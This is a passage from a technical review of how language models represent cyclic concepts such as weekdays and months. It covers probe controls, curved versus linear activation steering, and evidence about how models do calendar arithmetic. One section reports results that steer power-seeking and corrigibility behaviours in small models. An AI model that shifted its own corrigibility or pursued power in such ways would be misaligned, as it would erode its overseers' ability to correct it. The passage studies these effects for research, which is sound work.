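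Testing on new prompts does not reveal whether a probe has fitted an arbitrary circle to the seven day centroids. If the training set contains all seven days, the held-out prompts only repeat them, and the probe will place new Mondays where it placed the old ones. Collecting more prompts does not help either, because there are still only seven centroids. The five-dimensional reduction is still the usual method, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it too. The risk of an arbitrary fit is much smaller for twelve months than for seven days.

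### Controls for a flexible probe

Given this calculation, an obvious control is to refit the probe with the days in shuffled order. Rotating or reflecting the circle leaves R² unchanged, so seven days have only 360 different orders, and a researcher can try them all. The true order should give a higher R² than nearly all the others. Orders that step through the week two or three days at a time may also fit well if the curve has ripples. Twelve months have almost 20 million orders, so a researcher would have to test a random sample of them.

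The shuffle has to move whole days rather than individual prompts to test whether the days form a circle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffles labels across individual examples in a probe for a model's beliefs about a hidden state, then refits the probe with the same number of dimensions and the same penalty. This suits a label that differs from example to example. With weekdays, it would give the same label to a mixture of Mondays and Thursdays, and the score would fall sharply even if the centroids were in no order. Beating that control would show only that the activations distinguish the days.

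A shuffled order is a control task, like the random word labels of Hewitt and Liang. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. Cutting the hidden layer of their small neural network from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real task almost unchanged. Dropout, the most popular remedy for overfitting in probes, did not reliably help. For the circular probe, selectivity is the R² for the true order minus the average R² for shuffled orders. With seven days and five random dimensions, it can be at most about 1/6 on average, so even a perfect circle scores only slightly higher than shuffled orders do.

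*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language and leaves a rather trivial task. This criticism matters little for weekdays, where the real task also gives each word one fixed label. More relevant here, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. The fit of shuffled orders also depends on the activations, and it improves when the centroids spread evenly over many dimensions. A researcher should therefore compute the control at the same layer of the same network rather than use 5/6 as a universal baseline.

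Holding out a whole concept value is a stricter test than shuffling. Suppose we fit the circular probe to six days of the week and test it on the seventh. If the centroids lie on a circle in the right order, the six days determine the probe, and it places the seventh correctly. If the centroids are random points in a high-dimensional space, a probe trained on all seven days can still fit them very well, but one trained on six fails on the seventh. The missing day has almost nothing in common with the directions the probe has learned, so the prediction is close to the average of the other six targets, which lies on the opposite side of the circle from the correct answer.

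Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, ran such a test on the embeddings of six language models. Their probe learns a set of sine waves, each with its own frequency, phase and amplitude, and chooses the value whose waves best match the activation. When trained on all values but one, it correctly identified the missing value for 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months in every model. It always missed the first item in the list, Monday or January, and when they reversed the list, it missed Sunday or December instead. They therefore suspect that the probe fails at the value zero. An earlier sine-based probe got between 3 and 7 weekdays right on the same test. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a circular probe predicted the last digit of numbers with 84 per cent accuracy from the embeddings of a model trained on nine-digit addition.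 For a model trained on three-digit addition, its accuracy was 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

A probe should also work in contexts unlike those it was trained on. Štefánik and colleagues trained number probes for Llama 3.2 1B on ordinary text and on artificial arithmetic prompts. The probes trained on ordinary text worked on both, but those trained on arithmetic did not work on ordinary text. The weekday experiments use a single template, so their probes may not work on other text either. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found a similar failure with bracket nesting. The activations separated depths cleanly in the training data, but the probe did not work reliably on held-out tokens, probably because depth was correlated with particular bracket characters and the probe could read those instead of depth.

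Another control is to compare the trained network with an untrained one, as Kutluozen and colleagues did for their vision models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison standard practice. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and the usual statistical methods of the time indicated activity related to emotion. Similarly, the paper trains a sentiment probe on a language model with random weights, and the probe achieves better than trivial accuracy.

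Even a curve that passes these controls may belong to a different concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. An apparent curve for the answer's last digit could therefore be a curve for the product of the two numbers' last digits. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. They compared how well shapes such as a circle and a helix fit the activations with how well a cubic polynomial did, since a cubic can bend but cannot repeat. They then removed the directions of related concepts from the activations and repeated the comparison. If a shape's advantage over the polynomial did not grow, they classed the shape as inherited from the related concepts.

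Without any preprocessing, 89 per cent of their combinations of model, task, layer and concept were decodable. But of the 1,330 cases they could test for inheritance, 81 per cent were inherited, including all 30 cases for the last digit in multiplication. Only 46 passed every test, the last of which was whether removing the shape's directions changed the output. This number depends on strict thresholds and on which related concepts they listed, but the thresholds alone can't explain so large a drop. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others (42 and 41 per cent of cases), so a curve can affect the output and still be attributed to the wrong concept.

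### One feature or two?

The two dimensions of a plane found by a probe might encode a single concept, or two unrelated ones that the researcher happened to plot together. Engels and colleagues defined two ways in which a two-dimensional feature can be broken down into simpler ones. The feature is separable if some rotation of the plane makes its coordinates a and b statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b); their example is latitude and longitude. The feature is a mixture if it consists of parts that never occur together and at least one part has fewer than two dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

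Real activations rarely meet either definition exactly, so they measure degrees. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations:

S = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, and is zero if the two are independent. They estimate it at 1,000 angles by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. Four equally common points at the corners of a square give S = 0, because one coordinate then doesn't help in guessing the other. On a circle, knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine, whatever the rotation, so S is high.

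The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band across the plane:

M = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

Here f is the point, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε, chosen as 0.1, sets its relative width. If a feature is often absent along some direction, many points fall in one band and M is high. For seven equally common points on a regular heptagon, a band can contain only two, so M is 2/7. A feature that needs both dimensions should have a high S and a low M.

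They applied the tests to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after grouping the sparse features of its activations into 1,000 clusters. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by the product of S and 1 − M. Combining the two indices differently put the months 105th. The tests can therefore help narrow a search, but a cluster's exact rank means little.

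High scores do not show that the points form a circle, because the tests do not use the labels. Seven tight clusters scattered at random over a plane would also have a high S, since one coordinate usually identifies the cluster and so predicts the other. The result also depends on the sample of text. For example, latitude and longitude are not independent among American places, because the country is not a rectangle and its population is unevenly spread.

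The more basic limit, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge, is that both definitions are purely statistical and involve no intervention. GPT-2 has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better, and interventions on their circles changed the answers. Even a capable model may use less of a curve than a probe finds. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct places numbers on a curve but compares them along a single direction.

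## Why does one steering vector fail to move a curved concept?

On the weekday circle, the direction to the next day depends on the starting day, so no single steering vector works for all seven. Arithmetic on an ideal circle shows how large the errors can be, and experiments show which of them occur in real models.

### One day later, from seven starting days

Place the days on a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 51.4 degrees round. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.623, 0.782), so the vector from Monday to Tuesday is

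v = (−0.377, 0.782)

Adding v to Monday gives Tuesday exactly. But Friday is at (−0.901, −0.434), and adding v to it gives (−1.278, 0.348), at an angle of about 165 degrees. The nearest day is Thursday, at 154 degrees, so v moves Friday one day earlier instead of one day later.

| Starting day | Correct result | Angle after adding v | Distance from centre | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 51° | 1.00 | Tuesday |
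| Tuesday | Wednesday | 81° | 1.58 | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 109° | 1.86 | Wednesday |
| Thursday | Friday | 136° | 1.76 | Thursday |
| Friday | Saturday | 165° | 1.32 | Thursday |
| Saturday | Sunday | 198° | 0.63 | Friday |
| Sunday | Monday | 0° | 0.25 | Monday |

Three of the seven starting days end up nearest the correct day, two stay where they were, and two move backwards. Only Monday lands on the circle.

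Adding a larger multiple of v does not help, because as the multiple grows, the starting point matters less and every day ends up at an angle near 116 degrees, closest to Wednesday. A large fixed vector can therefore override a concept's old value and set it to one particular value, which is how Modell's release-year interventions worked, but it cannot shift every value by the same amount.

Averaging all seven next-day vectors to cancel what is peculiar to each day does not help either. The seven steps lead from Monday round the loop and back to Monday, so their sum is zero, and so is their average. The same is true of any closed loop. If a researcher estimates each step from separate prompts, sampling noise makes the average slightly different from zero, and rescaling it to a standard length produces a steering vector made only of noise.

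The problem is specific to adding a vector. Rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees about the centre of the circle moves each of the seven days to the next, using the same matrix for every day. The rotation displaces each starting point differently, which adding a fixed vector cannot do.

### Steering along the probe's own axis

On an open curve, the average step from one value to the next points along the straight line from the first value to the last. On the half circle (cos z, sin z), this is the horizontal axis, which is also the direction that the best linear probe reads. The probe is almost perfect, so this seems like a good direction to steer along.

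At the midpoint of the arc, z = 90 degrees, the activation is (0, 1). Moving it one unit in the direction of larger values gives (−1, 1). This raises the probe's reading by 1.273 radians, or 73 degrees, but the nearest point of the arc is now at 135 degrees, only 45 degrees further along, and the activation is 1.41 from the centre instead of 1. A second unit raises the reading to 236 degrees, 146 above where it started, although the scale ends at 180. The nearest point of the arc is then at 153 degrees.

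The probe's reading and the nearest point on the arc disagree more when steering begins at the start of the arc. Moving left from (1, 0) takes the activation straight through the centre to (−1, 0). The probe's reading rises evenly from 17 degrees through 90 to 163, as if the concept were passing through every value in turn. But the nearest point on the arc stays at 0 degrees for the first half of the move, then jumps to 180.

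We cannot use the probe to check steering along its own weight vector w. Adding αw to an activation raises the weighted sum w · h by α times the squared length of w, for any activation and any network. This rise follows from algebra, so it gives no evidence about the concept. A multi-dimensional probe is a better check here because it measures both coordinates. At (−1, 1), it gives the correct angle of 135 degrees and also shows that the activation has left the arc.

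### Between two known values

These examples combine three failures that need separate tests. A vector measured at one starting value can be wrong at another. A straight path between two values can skip the values in between. The altered activation can also leave the curve and enter a region that ordinary inputs never reach, where training has not shaped the model's response.

A single vector can still move an activation between two known centroids. If the activation starts at the Monday centroid, adding the vector from Monday to Thursday moves it to the Thursday centroid, which is also where a curved path would end. A researcher who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" instead of "Monday" therefore doesn't need to follow the curve.

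The straight line from Monday to Thursday differs from the arc between the endpoints, and its midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The angle along the line still increases steadily from 0 to 154 degrees, so the line passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, but quickly. One of them is the nearest day for only 29 per cent of the line, compared with two thirds of the arc. Suppose the later layers score each day by the inner product of its centroid with the activation, sharply enough to give a day 96 per cent probability at its own centroid. At the line's midpoint they would then give Tuesday and Wednesday 40 per cent each, and Monday and Thursday 9 per cent each, which is less certain than usual but sensible.

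If the seven centroids are instead mutually orthogonal, every point on the line from Monday to Thursday has an inner product of zero with Tuesday and Wednesday. The nearest centroid is Monday for the first half of the line and Thursday for the second, never Tuesday or Wednesday. Real centroids fall between these two cases. If straight steering skips values, it may be because the centroids are well separated in many dimensions, which a plot of the two main dimensions would not show.

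How much a straight path differs from a curved one depends on the distance. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares the two for the personas that a language model can adopt, using the ratio of the distance along the surface to the straight-line distance. It reports that the paths nearly coincide where the surface is locally flat, and that at high ratios the straight path crosses regions where no observed persona lies. On the weekday circle, the ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for days three apart. A low ratio does not show that the same vector will work from other starting points. The path from Monday to Tuesday is almost straight, but adding the same vector to Friday moves it back to Thursday.

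### Following the curve

The obvious remedy is to let the displacement depend on the starting value. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image generators, writes the change as

h′ = h + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

Here z is the current concept value, read from the activation, γ(z) is the point on the fitted curve for that value, and α is the desired change in the value. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, then the displacement is αw from every starting point and the formula reduces to ordinary steering. On a curve, the displacement depends on the starting point, so an error in decoding z also causes an error in steering.

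Wurgaft and colleagues tested curve-following steering in Llama 3.1 8B on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The weekday and month questions take the form "What day is two days after Monday?". The letter questions ask what comes one or two places after a given letter, and the age questions ask how old a person is who is some years older than another. The researchers took the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32 and averaged it over prompts with the same correct answer, so the Wednesday centroid includes both "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". These curves therefore describe the answer the model is about to give, not the starting day named in the question, which is a different quantity at a different token.

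After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions by principal component analysis, they fitted a cubic spline through the centroids. A cubic spline is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and here it passes exactly through every centroid. For weekdays and months it closes into a loop. If s(u) is the point at position u along the spline, the two paths from u₀ to u₁ are

linear: (1 − t) s(u₀) + t s(u₁)

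curve-following: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

The first path averages two activations, and the second averages two positions and then looks up the activation. At each of the 50 points on each path, the researchers put the new activation into 16 prompts, whose own answers varied, and recorded the probability of every possible answer and the total probability of all other tokens.

Steering along the curve moved the probability through neighbouring values in order. Linear steering made it jump between values that were not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths, unrelated tokens became more probable than any single value of the concept. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives the example of steering from Monday to Friday in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. Steering along the curve moved the probability from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday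 to Friday, while steering in a straight line moved it to tokens that are not days.

In that example, the curved path from Monday to Friday is the longer way around the loop, because Friday is four days after Monday but only three days before the next Monday. On an ideal circle, the straight line between them therefore passes closest to Sunday and Saturday. A researcher steering along a fitted loop has to choose which way to go around, a choice that a straight path doesn't involve.

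### How large was the difference?

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. For two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the distance

D(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

which is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. The deviation of a path is the distance from its output to the nearest point on the output curve, summed over the 50 steps.

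| Task | Curve-following | Linear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The advantage is consistent, and the differences are far larger than the standard errors. But for weekdays, the linear deviation is also small. An even mixture of a confident "Monday" and a confident "Thursday" is about 0.35 from the curve, so a total of 0.93 over 50 steps is equivalent to fewer than three steps with that mixture. The model's output is nearly normal over most of the straight path. For ages, the linear deviation averages 0.27 per step, so the outputs are unusual along much of the path.

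This measure compares each output with the nearest point anywhere on the curve, so it does not detect jumps. A path that gave Monday's normal output for 25 steps and Thursday's for the next 25 would score zero. The evidence for jumps comes from plots of the probabilities along the paths. The deviations show that linear steering passes through outputs the model does not normally produce.

The comparison also favoured the curve for reasons that have little to do with curvature. The spline passes through the centroid of every intermediate value, whereas the linear path was built from only the two endpoints. At a layer so close to the output, inserting the average activation for the answer "Tuesday" should make the model answer "Tuesday", however the spline bends between centroids. A fairer baseline would connect the same centroids in the same order with straight segments. Wurgaft and colleagues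 did not test one, so their results do not separate the benefit of a smooth curve from the benefit of passing through the intermediate centroids.

The two methods also replaced different things. Curve-following steering changed only the 64 fitted dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Linear steering replaced the entire activation with a mixture of two centroids, erasing everything else the activation held about the prompt. This could have raised or lowered the linear deviation, and since the published figures are sums over whole paths, they do not show how much of the gap was already present at the endpoints. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, avoid the problem by adding a displacement to the original activation. For a prompt whose own day has centroid m, they use

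h′ = h + s(u) − m

Replacing s(u) with a point on the straight line would give a linear baseline that preserves exactly as much of the prompt as using s(u) does. They also found that steering changes the output in steps at layer 2 but smoothly at layer 28.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, reran both methods on the same four tasks and added a third. The spline requires the researcher to supply labelled centroids and their order. Their method instead trains a small network to map activations into a space where distances match the differences between the model's outputs, then steers along the shortest paths as measured in that space. It cut the deviation by a factor of 12 on weekdays and 2.4 on months, so the curve through the centroids was not always the best path. It did worse than the baselines on letters and ages. The comparison favours the new method,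 because its training target is closely related to the measure of success.

Their results also qualify the claim that moving between known centroids is safe. At the end of the path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable under the new method as under the better of the two older methods. A probability cannot exceed one, so the older methods must have averaged at most 71 per cent in their best task and 18 per cent in their worst. A centroid is an average over many prompts, and inserting it into a new prompt does not guarantee the answer it stands for.

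### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, for example one on which the probability passes from Thursday through Friday and Saturday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line between the two centroids and adjusted ten control points in 32 dimensions until the outputs matched. It used no information about the curve through the activations, which answers part of the objection that the curve was designed to outperform a straight line.

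The resulting paths bent towards that curve. The researchers measured how closely the paths matched it with a version of R squared based on each point's distance from the curve. For weekdays, the score was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The scores were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages.

This is better evidence than the forward experiment that the intermediate activations matter, because the search could have found any route that gave the right outputs. However, the score counts only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so a path could leave the curve in other directions without affecting the score. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty that kept the length of each activation close to a weighted average of the lengths at the two ends. By the triangle inequality, activations on the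 straight line between the ends are never longer than that average and are usually shorter, so the penalty pushes the path away from the line. The weekday search had no such penalty, so its result is the cleanest. Even there, the path had to pass through activations that produce Friday and Saturday, so it would probably leave the straight line whether or not the model used a smooth curve.

Two more experiments extended the forward comparison to other kinds of concept. In the first, the model processed long random walks over a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words, and its activations came to form a curved sheet laid out like the grid. Steering along the sheet moved the predicted position vertically or horizontally without changing the other coordinate, while steering in a straight line again made the position jump.

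The second used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. A linear probe read the car's position from the network's activations with an R squared of about 0.95. Yet the straight-line distance between two activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with the distance along the output curve, because the curve of positions folds back on itself. Frames decoded partway along a straight path showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while frames decoded along the curved path showed it moving smoothly up the hill. Linear steering therefore failed in the same representation where a linear probe was nearly perfect. The frames are the stronger evidence because the researchers computed the network's "output" probabilities for position from the distances between an activation and the position centroids, which builds in some agreement between the two curves.

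### Changing a mean without changing the spread

When the output is one of seven names, it is hard to tell what else a steering vector has disturbed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) chose a concept with a second quantity they could measure. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. They wanted to steer the mean while leaving the standard deviation at 100.

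As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the centroids of the last-layer activations traced a curve. The researchers steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700 by adding multiples of the difference between those two centroids. By the time the output mean reached 500, the standard deviation had grown well beyond 100. When they steered along a spline through the centroids instead, the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100.

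Linear steering need not have failed in this way. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and multiplies it by fixed weights to get a score for each number. These scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 100, the score of the number x is

−(x − μ)² / 20,000

Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives the expression for a mean of 500, plus a constant that does not affect the probabilities. If we ignore the rescaling, the standard deviation would therefore stay at 100 all along a straight line between two exactly normal outputs.

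The result changes if the model's scores level off for improbable numbers. If no score falls more than 4 below the peak, then at the halfway point 300, 500 and 700 all have an average score of −2, and the output is almost flat between them. So whether a straight path preserves the spread can depend on how the model scores very unlikely numbers. This account is idealised, but it shows that the inflated spread has to come from details of the model's scores, since changing the mean does not by itself require a curve.

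Steering with probe directions failed as well. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish nine values of the mean, and the probes' accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Steering with the difference between the probe weights for 700 and for 300 again distorted the standard deviation. They then changed the direction gradually along the path by interpolating between the weights for neighbouring values. This held the standard deviation steady, but only while the mean was between about 300 and 500. The probes themselves also worked only locally. One trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of values further along the scale.

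The linear baseline was at a disadvantage here too, because it had to reach a mean of 500 using only the centroids for 300 and 700, while the curve passed through the centroid for 500. Adding the difference between the centroids for 500 and 300 would also be linear steering, and it would move the average activation exactly to the target. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scaling one vector to cover the whole range, but it does not show that linear steering cannot produce a chosen mean.

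Ordinary inputs can also produce outputs with a wider spread, which lie off the curve for a standard deviation of 100. In another experiment, the numbers in the list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's output mean moved quickly to the new value, while the standard deviation grew and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Evidence for a new mean temporarily had the same side effect as the steering vector.

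Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether they could change the mean and the standard deviation together by adding an independent displacement for each. They fitted one curve for each quantity and added the displacements, but the sums did not match the real centroids. The displacement for a new mean depends on the current standard deviation, just as the displacement for the next weekday depends on the current day.

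### Behaviours with only two values

Most practical steering concerns behaviours such as power-seeking, where there are two centroids and no sequence of values between them. A curve can still matter here, because the activations on each side spread over a region, and different parts of the region may need different displacements. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that computes new coordinates from polynomial functions of the activation, moves along a straight line in those coordinates, and converts the result back into an activation. The same step produces a different displacement from each starting point. At the end, the method restores whatever part of the activation the coordinates miss.

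They first compared the curved method with linear steering on synthetic data, with two classes on separate patches of a sphere embedded in 512 dimensions. They varied the sphere's curvature from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. The curved method brought points about as close to the centre of the target class as linear steering did, or closer, in 72.9 per cent of the combinations. The two methods performed similarly at low curvature, but linear steering deteriorated sharply above a curvature of about 8.

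Raval and colleagues changed the sphere's size along with its curvature. They set the radius to 10 divided by the curvature, so it shrank by a factor of 200 over the range. A linear step of fixed length that was tiny on the largest sphere could overshoot the smallest one. The strengths also aren't comparable between methods, because one is measured in activation space and the other in the polynomial coordinates. Comparing each method at its own best strength, on spheres of equal size relative to the step, would separate the effect of curvature from that of overshooting.

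They then steered two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, they scored steering by the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. For four style traits, they scored it by the increase in the rating, out of 100, that another language model gave the text.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama, curved | Llama, linear | Phi, curved | Phi, linear |
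|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method beat linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on behaviours. On traits it won three, tied one and lost four, including a large loss on rudeness in Llama. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering fits the behaviour results but not the trait results.

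The linear baseline was a standard steering vector, the difference between the two class averages scaled to length one. It moved Phi's multiple-choice answers by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, although the same kind of vector changed the style of Phi's text by 61 to 90 points. The weak multiple-choice result could mean that the representation is strongly curved, or that the layer or range of strengths was poorly suited to the linear method. The 91-point gain on corrigibility could have either explanation too, especially since linear steering did slightly better on that behaviour in Llama.

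Raval and colleagues give more direct evidence that one vector is a compromise. For corrigibility in Llama, they sorted the activations of one class into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each, using the matching examples from the other class. The vectors differed substantially from one another and from the overall average. Yet this was also the case in which the average vector worked slightly better than the curved method. Clusters can also differ in topic or wording without lying along any curve. Steering each cluster with its own linear vector would test whether the curved method's benefit comes from adapting to the starting point or from following a curved surface.

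## Does the model compute with the curve that a probe finds?

If changing a point on the weekday circle changes a model's answer, the model must use the circle, but it may still do the arithmetic elsewhere. To find the day two days after Monday, a model could rotate Monday's point by two sevenths of a turn, or it could convert Monday to a number, add two and convert the sum back to a day. Both methods give the same answer, and with either one, moving the starting day along the circle would change the answer. Engels and colleagues showed that moving the day in this way works in two language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* later found that a closely related model answers such questions by adding numbers.

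### Writing a new day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues combined seven starting days with durations of one to seven days to make 49 weekday prompts. They combined twelve months with twelve durations to make 144 month prompts, such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Both models did very poorly on the same kind of problem written as explicit modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

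The intervention took place at the token that names the starting day or month. The circular probe described earlier reduces an activation h to five coordinates, Wh, and maps these to a point PWh near the target t(k) on a circle. To replace the starting day with day k′, the researchers set the activation to

h* = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(t(k′) − PWh̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation over all prompts, and PWh̄ is its position in the probe's plane. The pseudoinverse P⁺ converts the required movement in the plane into five coordinates, and Wᵀ converts those into a full activation. (The published formula has h̄ in place of PWh̄ at the end, but the dimensions only match with the projection.) The new activation has the ideal point for the chosen day's label in the plane and average values everywhere else, with nothing taken from a real prompt about that day. The researchers averaged the values outside the plane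 because the model might hold backup copies of the old day there, which would interfere with the change.

For each prompt, they tried every other starting value, which made 294 interventions per layer for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured the logit (the model's raw score) of the original answer minus that of the new answer, so a negative result means the new answer became more probable than the original. As baselines, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, replaced only its five leading coordinates, or replaced it with the average.

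In early layers, writing a point onto the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. Replacing the whole activation transfers everything it holds about the new day, so the circle's two dimensions were nearly enough to determine the answer. The circle intervention also usually did better than replacing the five leading coordinates, but the comparison is uneven because the five-coordinate patch left the rest of the original activation in place. That remainder may have held other information about the old day, which the circle intervention erased.

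In another experiment, the researchers moved the activation off the circle at layer 5 of Mistral 7B. They tried 21 radii between 0 and 2, with 100 angles each, and recorded which day had the highest logit. That day depended mainly on the angle, so the days occupied sectors of the plane. The sectors are evidence that the model uses both dimensions of the plane, because the days would have formed parallel stripes if it used only one direction.

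The sectors don't show that the model rotates anything. The later layers could instead compare the activation with seven stored directions, one for each day, and choose the day with the largest inner product. Doubling the radius doubles all seven products and doesn't change which is largest, so this lookup would also produce sectors. The model could then use the result in any way, including as a number to add.

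The circular probe itself is open to the objection that five coordinates can fit seven days in almost any order. A second plane, which Engels and colleagues found with a sparse autoencoder, helps to answer it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

ĥ = D ReLU(Eh)

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The matrix E, followed by ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), determines how much of each direction to use. Training needs no concept labels. It minimises the error in rebuilding h plus a penalty for using many directions at once. Because of this penalty, the autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, each representing a small part of it. Grouping directions by cosine similarity can then recover the circle's plane.

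At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, one such group gave a plane in which the weekdays formed a circle. The researchers picked this plane because it looked circular, but a probe with two coordinates has much less freedom to fit a wrong order than one with five. Interventions in this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe, so the new answer was typically about 7 times as probable as the original with the plane and 13 times with the probe. The autoencoder's plane also worked at other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the probe trained at layer 8 gave 0.03, so with the probe the two answers were about equally probable. A plane that works across layers is less likely to be an accident of fitting one layer's activations.

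### Where Llama combines the day and the offset

*Arithmetic in the Wild* gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The offsets in the month, weekday and hour questions ran up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. The researchers concluded that the model uses one addition mechanism for all four tasks. For the August question, it treats August as 8, computes 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

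The model's errors are a first hint that it may not add months by rotating around a circle. It answered every month question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 68 per cent for sums from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for sums from 25 to 36. On a circle, going from November to March is the same rotation as going from January to May, so crossing the end of the year should not matter. But larger sums also tend to have larger offsets, so the errors alone do not rule out rotation.

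The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month and the offset. Like the method described earlier, it patches part of the activation from a second prompt into the original one, but it learns which subspace to patch. Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts the subspace to maximize how often patching produces the answers that a hypothesis predicts.

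Suppose the question in the original prompt is which month comes two months after April, and the question in the second is which comes six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month, the patched model should answer "December", two months after October. If it holds the offset, the answer should be "October", six months after April. If it holds the result, the answer should be "April", the second prompt's correct answer. The researchers searched separately for each of these quantities at the last token in every layer, both before and after the layer's MLP.

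The results changed sharply at layer 18's MLP. Just before it, patching the starting value or the offset gave the predicted answer in 93 to 99 per cent of test pairs for weekdays, months and hours. Just after it, the success rate for patching the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the result now succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent of pairs. Plain addition showed the same change, although its two inputs were harder to separate even before the MLP, with success rates of 62 and 64 per cent.

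Training selected these 8- to 16-dimensional subspaces for their effect on the answer, so high success rates are less surprising than they would be for an ordinary probe. Most of the prompts in the test pairs had also appeared in training, though in other combinations. But the same search ran before and after the MLP, so its flexibility does not explain why the inputs stopped being separable just as the result appeared.

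The researchers then looked for the circle at these positions, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. At the token for the starting day or month, they found it in layers throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after patching could change the result. This suggests but does not prove that no circle existed at layer 18, because the probe searched only the five directions of greatest variance and could have missed a circle in smaller ones. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve after layer 28, when the model already had an answer arranged on a curve, so their interventions do not show how it calculated that answer.

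### A sum that remembers the extra year

Cross-task patching gives better evidence against rotation. The researchers took the last-token activation from "six months after August" and patched it into a plain addition prompt, within the combined subspaces for the two tasks' results. If layer 18 held the answer as a point on a circle of months, the patch would transfer "February" or perhaps the number 2. The model typically answered 14, the sum of 8 (for August) and 6 before it wraps around the year.

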